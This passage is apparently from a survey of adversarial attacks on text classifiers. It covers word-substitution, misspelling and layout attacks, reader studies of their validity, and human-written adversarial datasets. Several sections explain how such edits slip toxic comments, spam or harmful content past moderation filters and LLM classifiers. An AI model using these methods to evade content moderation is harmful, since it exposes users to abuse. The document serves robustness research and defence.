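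The attacks that still succeed are more troubling than the low percentages would indicate, because they can rely on variations people write all the time. One review advised readers to "skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films". About one short review in ten had a weak point of this kind, although finding it took a search.

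### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these reader studies. They applied nine word-level attacks to three sets of film and business reviews, and 378 people read a mixture of altered and original texts without seeing the two versions of any text side by side. For each text, participants said whether it was positive or negative and whether they thought a computer had altered it.

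| Attack | Readers gave the expected label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| Unaltered originals | 88.78% | 21.43% |

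Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers misclassified 28.14% of the altered texts. But readers also misclassified 11.22% of the unaltered texts, because some reviews are ambiguous and some readers are careless. The attacks therefore raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points overall. TextFooler raised it by about 3 points, and the error rates for TextFooler and the three other attacks at the top of the table did not differ significantly from the rate for the originals.

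The results for BAE and CLARE are different. With only two labels, 55.4% is barely better than chance. Both attacks, like BERTAttack, take their substitutes from a language model that fills in a blank. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" fit most of the same blanks, which probably explains why these attacks so often change readers' verdicts. It would also explain why readers were less suspicious of BAE and CLARE than of most attacks, since a word that suits its sentence looks natural even if it means the opposite of the original.

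TextFooler does badly on naturalness. Readers suspected that 61.5% of its texts had been altered, nearly three times the rate for original reviews. Suspicion depended heavily on clarity. Across all nine attacks, readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they found "very clear", which is close to the rate for original reviews.

Two features of the study probably raised the suspicion figures. Participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts, which someone browsing reviews would not. The sample also deliberately gave equal weight to light and heavy alteration, up to 40% of the words, while TextFooler changed about 17% of the words in short reviews when attacking BERT. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that suspicion rises with the share of words changed but validity doesn't, so the 85.9% figure for validity should be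 more reliable than the 61.5% figure for suspicion.

Their results on grammar are harder to use. They report that readers found grammar errors more often in texts they believed to be original, which would be very odd. But the question readers answered was whether a text *respects* the rules of grammar, so a "yes" means the reader saw no errors. If the answers were swapped when the table was made, readers found errors less often in the texts they believed to be original, and the paper's claim that grammar has little to do with suspicion no longer holds.

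### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni and colleagues had crowdworkers rate short film reviews on a five-point scale, which captures more than a yes-or-no question about whether the text was altered. A 1 meant the rater was very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer changed it, and a 5 meant the rater was very confident that a computer did change it. Unaltered reviews averaged 2.05 and those altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Raters gave a 4 or 5 to 17% of the unaltered reviews and 21% of the TextFooler reviews.

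This is hard to reconcile with the 61.5% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. Tonni and colleagues noticed the gap and recounted, treating every rating except 1 as a sign of suspicion. That gives 71% for altered texts in general, which they consider closer to the earlier 60.33%. But by the same count, raters suspected 61% of the untouched reviews, compared with 21.43% in the earlier study, so the similarity for altered texts is an accident of the threshold they chose.

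The even sampling of light and heavy alteration may account for part of the disagreement, but it can't explain why the two studies also rank the attacks differently. Tonni and colleagues found BAE much more suspicious than TextFooler, at 2.68, and say they don't know why. People are also not very consistent at this task. Of 315 reviews that three people rated, all three gave the same score to only 43.

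Readers' judgments also varied widely from text to text, which averages don't show. Tonni and colleagues reprint some of the Virginia group's examples with the votes of ten judges. When "rather special" became "rather singular", nine of the ten thought a person had written the review, as they had for the original. When "paper thin supporting characters" became "paper lean favours qualities", only three thought so.

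Tonni and colleagues used such ratings to train a model that predicts suspicion, then made TextFooler reject texts with a high predicted score. They had judges compare the old and new versions of 23 altered reviews that had looked especially bad, and in 18 cases a majority found the new version more human. The test was small and used hand-picked cases, but it suggests that much of the awkwardness comes from the filters rather than from word substitution itself.

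### People making the substitutions

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could find word swaps that keep the meaning, read well and still fool the model. They asked 43 crowdworkers to attack existing film reviews by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that most influenced the model and showed its new confidence after every change. Other people then rated the human and machine attacks on the same 170 reviews for sentiment and naturalness.

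The crowdworkers fooled the model on 48.8% of the reviews, and TextFooler fooled it on 99.4%. Raters judged that only 58% of the crowdworkers' successes kept the original sentiment, against 93% of TextFooler's. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough rate of valid successes of 28% for the crowdworkers and 92% for TextFooler. The human versions were not significantly more natural than the machine ones.

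The feedback may have encouraged the crowdworkers to change the sentiment of the reviews. The easiest way to make a model rate a bad review more positively is to make the review itself a little more positive, and the workers saw progress on the screen each time they did this. However, they needed only about 11 queries for each success that preserved the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

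One review called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". A crowdworker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles" to "amazes", and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Raters still found both versions clearly negative because they had read the whole review and not just that sentence. Long reviews repeat their verdict, so a swap that would reverse a short review may not reverse a long one. TextFooler's 93% comes from long reviews like this one.

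Three separate groups of readers have judged whether TextFooler's altered reviews keep their original positive or negative verdict, with similar results (92%, 85.9% and 93%). The altered reviews are mostly valid for this one task, although many are clumsy and some have lost part of their meaning.

### Whose mistake is it?

TextFooler relies on two models. *F* is the one under attack, and *S* scores how similar the altered text *x*′ is to the original *x*. The attack counts as a success when

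*F*(*x*′) ≠ *F*(*x*) and *S*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ ε

with ε as the minimum similarity. But *S* is a neural network too, and it can be wrong. If it gives a high score to a text that means something else, then *F* may have been right to change its answer. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls this a second-order adversarial example, because the model it fools is the filter.

His example comes from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If two bearded men are sitting side by side, it follows that "two men are sitting down". If the second sentence becomes "two women are standing down", the model under attack correctly labels the pair a contradiction. But the sentence encoder still rates the two versions of the second sentence as similar enough in meaning, so the attack counts the model's correct label as an error when the mistake was the encoder's.

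In one first-order example, by contrast, the classifier is at fault. A review predicted that young science fiction fans would "stomp away in disgust". Changing "disgust" to "horror" and the opening "however" to "still" made BERT classify the review as positive.

Morris tested how easily the filters go wrong by replacing at least three words of a sentence with antonyms and counting how often the similarity score stayed above the threshold ε. He then counted how often an ordinary synonym attack fooled a classifier under the same ε, and plotted one rate against the other as ε varied. The filter's quality score is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two highest rates, so an area of 0.105 with highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5. A filter that can't tell synonyms from antonyms scores 0.

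The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine classifiers. BERTScore, a rival measure, did worse on all nine. At any threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. Morris suggests that most published adversarial examples may therefore be real errors by the classifier.

That inference is weak because he compared the success rates of two different searches, one for synonyms and one for antonyms, and neither rate measures what share of an actual attack's output is invalid. Antonyms also don't always reverse a sentence's meaning. One of his examples changes "please those who love" such films to "displease those who hate" them, which leaves the reviewer's opinion roughly the same.

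Readers' labels give a better estimate. If the drop from 88.78% measures how often an attack changed the correct label, then the filter wrongly let through about 3% of TextFooler's successes on reviews and about 33% of BAE's and CLARE's. Adding BAE's output to the training data with the original labels would train the model on many wrong labels.

### When the text only has to pass a filter

Like the pirate with the boxing match, someone sneaking an insult past a filter may not care whether the text looks natural. But the text still has to be valid, which here means it conveys the insult. CLARE would be a poor choice if it fails to preserve insults as often as it did the verdicts of reviews.

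The attack also works only if no human moderator checks what the filter lets through. The recipients must tolerate strange wording, which rules out phishing and fake reviews. The attacker must be able to try hundreds of versions and see the filter's confidence each time, because TextFooler needs it to rank words, but a public comment box usually shows only whether the comment appeared.

Someone in that position also has no reason to use near-synonyms. The embedding, the part-of-speech filter and the grammar check are meant to make the result read well. A person posting an insult who doesn't need it to read well can misspell the word or use a different insult.

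Jin and colleagues also attacked a fake news detector, and found it easy to make a real article look fake but much harder to make a fake one look real. Only the second helps someone spread fake news, so a single attack success rate that combines the two overstates the danger.

None of the reader studies shows how valid these attacks are against real filters, because almost all the texts that people labelled were reviews, and websites don't filter out film reviews for being negative. The 85.9% figure doesn't measure whether a threat is still threatening after it has been reworded.

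### Variants written by language models

Newer attacks drop the synonym list and have a language model rewrite the text. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two such attacks on tasks where someone would have a motive to fool the classifier: detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The classifiers were also large language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, given an instruction but no special training.

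The more elaborate version succeeded on 47% to 97% of inputs against GPT-4o, depending on the task, and on 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B. Sultana and colleagues also tested an earlier method, in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without analyzing why the classifier answers as it does. That method never succeeded on more than 1.15% of inputs. These 2024 models may still be vulnerable to attacks like TextFooler, though, because it uses the model's confidence to guide its word choices.

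These rates also depend on a filter, in this case another language model that scores how similar the two texts are. Against Llama-3-70B, the simpler version had the higher success rate on spam, but when Sultana and colleagues read some of the results, they found that many of its "successes" were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama had still scored them as highly similar. A spam message that has lost its offer may not be spam any more, in which case the classifier was right and the filter was wrong. They recommend GPT-4o for scoring similarity, which may well be better, but one model would still be checking another's output.

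Readers might find a language model's free rewrites more natural than TextFooler's texts, because the model writes fluent sentences and doesn't have to fit a substitute word into an existing one. Validity is the greater worry, because a free rewrite can drop the detail that made the message harmful, and readers can't tell from the fluent text that anything is missing. BAE and CLARE already showed this pattern with single words.

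A language model's ratings can't replace readers' ratings here. Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their reviews for suspicion on the same scale as the crowdworkers, and its scores were better at separating altered reviews from untouched ones than at predicting how suspicious people would be. For the rewritten spam and abuse, the useful test would have people label the originals and the rewrites without knowing which is which. The test needs the originals because readers mislabelled 11% of the untouched reviews, and without that baseline, errors of this kind would have been attributed to the attacks.

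## Misspellings and look-alike characters

People constantly misspell words, by accident and on purpose, and readers usually still understand them. Replacing a word with a near-synonym, as TextFooler does, can change what a sentence means. Attacks that edit single characters could therefore produce more realistic inputs than TextFooler, but the best-known ones use edits selected for how much they harm the model's performance, and the result may be text that nobody has ever typed.

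### Choosing which letter to change

HotFlip attacks a classifier that takes in text one letter at a time. As Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) explain in *HotFlip*, such a model stores each character as a list with one slot for every letter in its alphabet. The slot for the letter that is there holds a 1, and all the others hold 0. Swapping one letter for another moves the 1 to a different slot. The gradient gives a slope *g* for every slot, including the empty ones, so the attack can estimate how much any swap would raise the loss *L*:

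estimated rise in *L* = *g*(new letter) − *g*(old letter)

One HotFlip example is a news item about Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". Suppose the slope at the last letter of "mood" is −0.4 for "d", 0.3 for "n" and 2.1 for "P" (these numbers are invented). Changing "d" to "n" would raise the loss by about 0.7, and changing it to "P" would raise it by about 2.5. HotFlip would reject "moon" in any case, because it avoids creating real words that might change the meaning. With "mooP", the classifier changed its label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

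Testing every swap in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 would take 13,800 runs of the model. HotFlip estimates the effect of every swap from one run and one gradient computation. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a swap isn't small because it moves a 1 to another position in the model's input. The attack therefore keeps ten partly altered texts at each step instead of only the top-ranked one. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. The changes barely affected people sorting the same kind of articles by topic, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on clean articles and 85.71% on altered ones.

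*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack that needs the model's confidence but no gradient. It first picks the words to change, then edits them more or less at random. To score "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", one of its rules compares the model's output on "This is definitely my favorite" with its output on "This is definitely my". It then compares the outputs on "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant", and adds the two differences, with a weight on the second. In each of the highest-scoring words, the attack swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one. "Computer" can become "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer".

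The models that Gao and colleagues mainly attacked look up whole words in a dictionary. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and perhaps 50,000 dictionary entries, so almost any edit turns a word into an "unknown" one. On spam detection, 30 edits to emails averaging 190 words cut a model's accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%, compared with 67.8% when the same number of edits were made to randomly chosen words.

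The budget of 30 edits is much larger relative to the news articles in the same study, which average 41 words. DeepWordBug cut accuracy on them from 90.5% to 21.3%, but it could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average article. Random edits with the same budget reportedly left accuracy at 89.3%, which is hard to believe if they made most of the words unknown to the model.

Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the words by gradient. This did less damage than DeepWordBug, and on the spam emails it did less than choosing words at random. They conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a word with "unknown" is a large one.

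### What happens to one word

A typo causes different problems in models that look words up in a dictionary than in models that take in text another way. One edit in the HotFlip experiments changed "local" to "loral".

| How the model takes in text | "local" | "loral" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words from a dictionary | Its own entry | "Unknown", like every other unlisted string |
| Word pieces (tokens) | Probably one familiar token | Perhaps "l" and "oral" |
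| Single letters | A representation of "local" | A representation closest to "moral" and "coral" |

The split in the middle row is illustrative, since each model has its own list of tokens, but most current language models store common words whole and build rare strings from shorter pieces, which may have misleading associations of their own. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the neighbours in the bottom row. They point out that a letter-based model has to assign every possible string a position, which can put a typo near an unrelated word. Human readers use the rest of the sentence to understand "loral".

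### Typos that people really made

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared synthetic spelling errors with errors people had made. They took the French errors from Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They inserted these errors into transcripts of talks in each language, replacing every word for which they had one. The synthetic errors included words with all their letters scrambled and words with one letter replaced by a neighbouring key.

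The next table shows how well one letter-based system translated German into English after different kinds of training. It uses BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| Trained on | Clean text | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
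| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| A mixture of all three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of error gave almost no protection against the others, and neither kind of synthetic error helped with human ones. Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the human errors in German and found two common types that their synthetic errors didn't include. About a third followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren".

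The score of 34.6 after training on human errors probably overstates how well the system handles misspellings it hasn't seen. Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list, which for German covers only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 errors per word. The system may have learned many of these misspellings individually without learning much about how people misspell.

A spelling checker recovered about a third of the loss in German. Google Translate scored 38.7 on clean German text and 18.6 on text with human errors. Accepting the checker's first suggestion for each detected mistake raised the score to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible endings, the corrections made the translation slightly worse.

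Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, showed that the failure of synthetic training was partly a failure to choose the right errors. They left 60% of the training words clean and gave the rest an equal mix of swapped, substituted, deleted and inserted letters. They tested on human errors at several rates, again translating German into English:

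| Share of words misspelled by human errors | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic typos |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest rate of misspelling, training on synthetic errors recovered half of the lost score. Deleted letters mattered most. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletions from the training mix, the score fell from 23.34 to 14.96. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that people often leave letters out.

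The other rows matter more for ordinary use, because almost nobody misspells 39% of their words, even though each typo in these tests is one that somebody made. When 2.4% of words were misspelled, the untreated system lost only about 1.5 points. Synthetic training raised the score on misspelled text by 0.22 points and lowered it on clean text by 0.67. Differences that small may be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect the training to help careful typists much.

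The training did not help on Reddit posts either, where it raised scores by half a point in one direction of translation and lowered them by half a point in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that typos are a small part of what makes such posts hard to translate. The posts also contain new words, foreign terms, emoticons and shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique", and deleting random letters produces none of these.

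Training on letter swaps chosen by gradient may improve a classifier's accuracy on unaltered text when training on random swaps doesn't. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on HotFlip's swaps, its error rate on unaltered articles fell from 8.27% to 7.65%, or about 47 fewer mistakes on 7,600 articles. Training on random swaps raised the error rate to 8.60%. The gain from HotFlip is small and comes from one model. Like the similar gain on handwritten digits, it doesn't show that the classifier's errors on altered and unaltered inputs have a common cause.

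### Spellings meant to get past a filter

People have been misspelling insults for years to get them past filters on moderated sites. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 600,000 spellings from 18 million sentences of online text. Many of these spellings also add meaning. "DemocRATs" adds a second insult, and "diiirty" adds emphasis.

ANTHRO finds variants of a word by indexing every spelling in its collection by sound. It keeps the opening letters, drops the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar consonants sharing a digit. It also treats symbols as the letters they resemble, such as "0" for "o". "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263 and differ by few letters, so ANTHRO accepts one as a variant of the other. To attack a text, it ranks the words by importance, much as TextFooler does, and replaces the important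 ones with spellings from the collection.

Le and colleagues then checked how many of each attack's misspellings of offensive words people actually use. For Reddit, they checked misspellings of five words and counted only those that at least 50 commenters wrote. For news sites, they used a list of over 3,000 words and 34 million comments. The last two columns of the table show average results for attacks on RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, across three sets of toxic and abusive comments. The final column is the attack success rate after software stripped accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected spelling.

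| Attack | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments | Success on raw text | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO (collected spellings) | 82.4% | 55.7% | 85% | 84% |
| TextBugger (imitated typos) | 51.6% | 7.1% | 79% | 64% |
| VIPER (accented letters) | 3.2% | 0.13% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alike characters) | 0% | 0.27% | 44% | under 2% |

VIPER fooled RoBERTa almost every time, but a routine cleaning step nearly eliminated its success. BERT, which strips accents by default, was fooled only 1% to 13% of the time. Reporting only the RoBERTa result would therefore omit how easily this serious weakness can be fixed. The spellings collected by Le and colleagues survived the cleaning because they follow no fixed rule, and a checker built around common misspellings can't cover every repeated letter.

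The zero for DeepWordBug needs careful interpretation because Le and colleagues tested a version that substitutes look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one, and because the Reddit figure is based on only 31 spellings. The version that Gao and colleagues describe swaps and drops ordinary letters, as TextBugger does, and people surely type more misspellings of that kind.

Readers who compared ANTHRO's texts with TextBugger's found ANTHRO's closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. They preferred "stuupid" to "sutpid" and "dummb" to "dub". Some judged a spelling by searching Reddit for it, a reasonable test of whether people use it.

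But a text built from real spellings can still be one that nobody would send. *Perturbations in the Wild* reports tests of Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, on 200 toxic comments. Perspective scored 0.95 on the original comments for what the paper calls precision, apparently the share it recognised as toxic. The score fell to 0.90 when a quarter of the words were replaced with randomly chosen human spellings, and to 0.82 when half were. It fell to 0.12 when a search chose the words and spellings to defeat the detector, using both human spellings and TextBugger's.

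The random replacements are closer to the misspellings a detector receives from many people who don't check the result, while the search is closer to what one determined person could do with access to the detector's scores. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a later paper on the same collection, counts an altered spelling as an adversarial example only if it fools a model. Most of the 600,000 spellings have not yet been shown to fool any particular filter.

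The collection also helped with defence. Le and colleagues trained BERT on human spellings from a separate set of news comments, and ANTHRO's success rate against it fell from 71–82% to 30–41%. The retrained model also performed better than Perspective when they randomly replaced words with human spellings. Training moderation models on some of the spellings people use therefore seems to help them handle others.

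### What readers see in the layout

A text's visual layout can also carry a message. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) arranged harmless text so that harmful expressions embedded in it stood out to readers. Moderation models mostly process text as a sequence of tokens, which loses much of that arrangement. The thirteen moderation systems tested, including commercial services and openly available models, detected less than 1% of the harmful content, while people recognised it more than 86% of the time. The attacker needed only three queries to the detector and no gradient.

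These texts don't need to pass as ordinary prose, because a reader who notices the odd layout has received the message. The 86% may be somewhat high for casual readers, because participants had seen content warnings and knew that something unpleasant might appear. The study doesn't measure how often people post such texts, but it does show that a moderation system can do well on standard tests and still miss what its users can plainly see.

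### Can cheap misspellings protect against careful synonyms?

In one comparison, DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example, while TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, took 0.7. If training on DeepWordBug's misspellings also protected a model against synonym attacks, developers could skip the slower method. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They call DeepWordBug's examples unrealistic and TextFooler's realistic, partly because a spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

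The table shows the accuracy of a small relative of BERT under attack by TextFooler, after one training pass on clean text and four on adversarial text.

| Test | Clean training only | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on misspellings gave a model between an eighth and a third of the protection against TextFooler that training on TextFooler's own examples gave. This comparison favours the model trained on TextFooler's examples, since it faced the same attack it had trained on. Misspellings did relatively better against PWWS, a synonym attack that neither model had trained on, giving between a third and just over half of the protection that TextFooler's examples gave. Extending the training from 5 passes to 20 didn't close the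 gap.

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal representations of the texts. Both attacks moved these representations in similar directions, which may explain why training on misspellings helped at all. But the representations of misspelled texts clustered together, while those of TextFooler's texts spread over a wider area, so the training left much of that area uncovered.

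The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Training on impossible inputs completely protected a detector of botnet traffic (messages from hijacked computers) against the feasible attack, but it gave a malware detector little or no benefit. Whether an unrealistic example is useful for training seems to depend on how it changes the model, which is hard to predict from the example's appearance.

The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are also questionable for text. Dyrmishi and colleagues take their four criteria for realism from the Virginia group and state that synonym attacks meet them, but the Virginia group's results and Dyrmishi and colleagues' own later reader study both suggest that the synonym attack TextFooler often doesn't. A spelling checker flags human typos too, so its 87.4% shows that DeepWordBug's words are misspelled but is little evidence of whether people would misspell them that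 way. On a site where users write "mor0ns", the misspellings may be more realistic than the synonym substitutions. The experiment's firmer result is that protection against one kind of edit only partly protects against another.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The people who wrote "mor0ns" did not need to compute gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that this is typical, and that research has concentrated on attackers who hardly exist. This collaboration between academic and industry researchers includes a literature review and an analysis of a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real attack.

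Other work supports them on the practical obstacles. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see a deployed intrusion detector's gradients and usually can't query it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research on black-box attacks often assumes more queries than real systems allow. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented "real-world" cases and found that some were academic demonstrations without malice and that ordinary security measures, such as restricting who may use a model's predictions, could largely prevent others.

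However, defenders have to prepare for attackers who adapt. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and it shows how to bypass seven of nine defences from a single conference. Many of these had seemed strong because they stopped the usual gradient-based attacks from working. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the model is meant to set an upper limit on what someone with less knowledge could achieve.

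In practice, though, a failed search doesn't establish that limit, because a better search may still succeed. The broken defences show this, as does DeepWordBug, which did more harm without gradients than the gradient-based ranking did. Passing a gradient-based test therefore doesn't guarantee that a text model is safe, even against people who don't use gradients.

The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence too. A message that gets past a filter may never appear in the records of blocked messages. Someone who does notice it can see the strange spelling but can't tell whether the writer found it using gradients, by trial and error or on Reddit. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found attacks on deployed models that the media had not covered, though these were less common than other security incidents. This doesn't mean that any of those attackers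 used gradients.

The argument by Apruzzese and colleagues supports the view that a developer with limited time should start with low-effort attacks, because those are the ones known attackers use. It can't establish that nobody uses gradients or that nobody will start. The worst-case experiments are evidence that a determined attacker could do great damage, but they don't show how many such attackers there are.

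Access to gradients may be the least important part of the disagreement. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This takes more attempts, so the number of queries a system allows, and whether it reveals its confidence, may matter more than whether its gradients stay secret. A limit on queries would slow DeepWordBug down considerably, but it would do little against a working spelling that other users can copy, or against the layouts that Yang and colleagues tested, which needed three tries.

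## Examples written by people to defeat a model

A person who wants to defeat a model can write new text, see how the model answers, and try again, instead of changing the words or letters of an existing text. Around 2019, researchers began paying crowdworkers to do this on a large scale because they wanted harder tests after models had reached near-human scores on the standard ones.

### Writing until the model fails

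Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. They collected examples in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct".
2. The writer composes a statement that fits the label, and sees how probable the model considers each of the three labels.
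3. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
4. If the model chooses a different label, the writer explains why they think it failed. Two other people check the example, and a third breaks any tie.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left as the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement was "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither". The writer guessed that the word "believed" had made the statement seem ambiguous.

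After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new examples, including those that hadn't fooled the old one. In the second and third rounds they trained several copies and picked one at random for each try, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Model to defeat (the adversary) | Average tries | Statements the model got wrong | Wrong, and label confirmed by others |
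|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 3.4 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 6.4 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, on more varied passages | 6.4 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to SQuAD-style questions about Wikipedia passages. The writer asks a question and highlights the answer in the passage, and the model fails if its answer has an F1 score of 40 or less against the highlighted one. The resulting dataset, AdversarialQA, has 12,000 questions written against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Writers succeeded on 59.4% of their attempts against BiDAF and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

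### Valid and natural, but how common?

Most of these examples are valid because other people check them. In AdversarialQA, three more people answered each validation and test question, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded the 12% to 17% of questions for which none of the three gave the writer's answer. In Adversarial NLI, an expert reviewed 500 checked examples from each round and found only 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

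People can write very odd sentences when they are paid to confuse a machine, even though composing whole sentences themselves should make their examples seem natural. Unlike the crowdworkers who reworded film reviews, they don't have to fit substitutes into someone else's sentences. One passage in Adversarial NLI, for example, reports the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the statement written for it is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." It is grammatical, and two checkers agreed that it follows from the passage, but hardly anyone would describe a murder that way.

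Nothing in the procedure makes the examples resemble common inputs. A writer who notices that the model handles dates well will stop asking about dates, however often users ask about them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions with no model present, to fool BERT, or to fool ELECTRA, another pretrained model. All three groups saw the same passages and earned the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions, but those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 each time they succeeded.

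Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people to write questions either without a model or with the aim of fooling BERT. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that succeeded. The incentive therefore changed what people asked, and keeping only the successes changed the mixture again. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the two groups can't come from different kinds of people choosing different tasks.

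The mixture also changes with the model people are trying to defeat. On average, questions in SQuAD share a run of three words with the passage, while those written against RoBERTa share a run of two. In Adversarial NLI, 38% of the reviewed examples in the first round depended on numbers or quantities, compared with 10% in the third, although the passages had also changed by then.

### The case for collecting them

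Nie and colleagues started from evidence that models do well on fixed test sets by exploiting accidental patterns in them. For example, a model can often guess the label of a statement in the older datasets without seeing the passage, because people tend to write contradictions in certain ways. A test set collected the same way as the training data contains the same patterns and so hides this weakness, but a person who watches the model's answers can expose it.

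Their results support this. BERT scored 91.3% on one standard test of the task and about 86.5% on another, yet untrained crowdworkers regularly found statements it got wrong. Training on the new examples also helped with later ones. BERT's accuracy on the first round's test rose from 0% to 57.3% after it trained on two rounds of data. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds and the older collections, scored 73.8% on the first round's test, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third, so the tests became harder as the adversary improved. If a model eventually scores well on all three tests, researchers can collect another round.

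Some of the improvement carried over to tests that nobody had written to defeat these models. When Nie and colleagues added their data to RoBERTa's training, its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on a test of numerical reasoning and by 4 to 5 points on a test involving antonyms. Its scores changed by less than a point on tests of negation and misleading word overlap, although the paper also lists these as areas where the data helps.

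Its scores on the standard tests barely changed either. Nie and colleagues present this as good news, because the new data did no harm. But it also means that repairing these weaknesses did not noticeably reduce errors on ordinary examples of the task. Either the weaknesses rarely affected those examples, or the standard tests miss the same problems that made the new data necessary.

### Zero by construction

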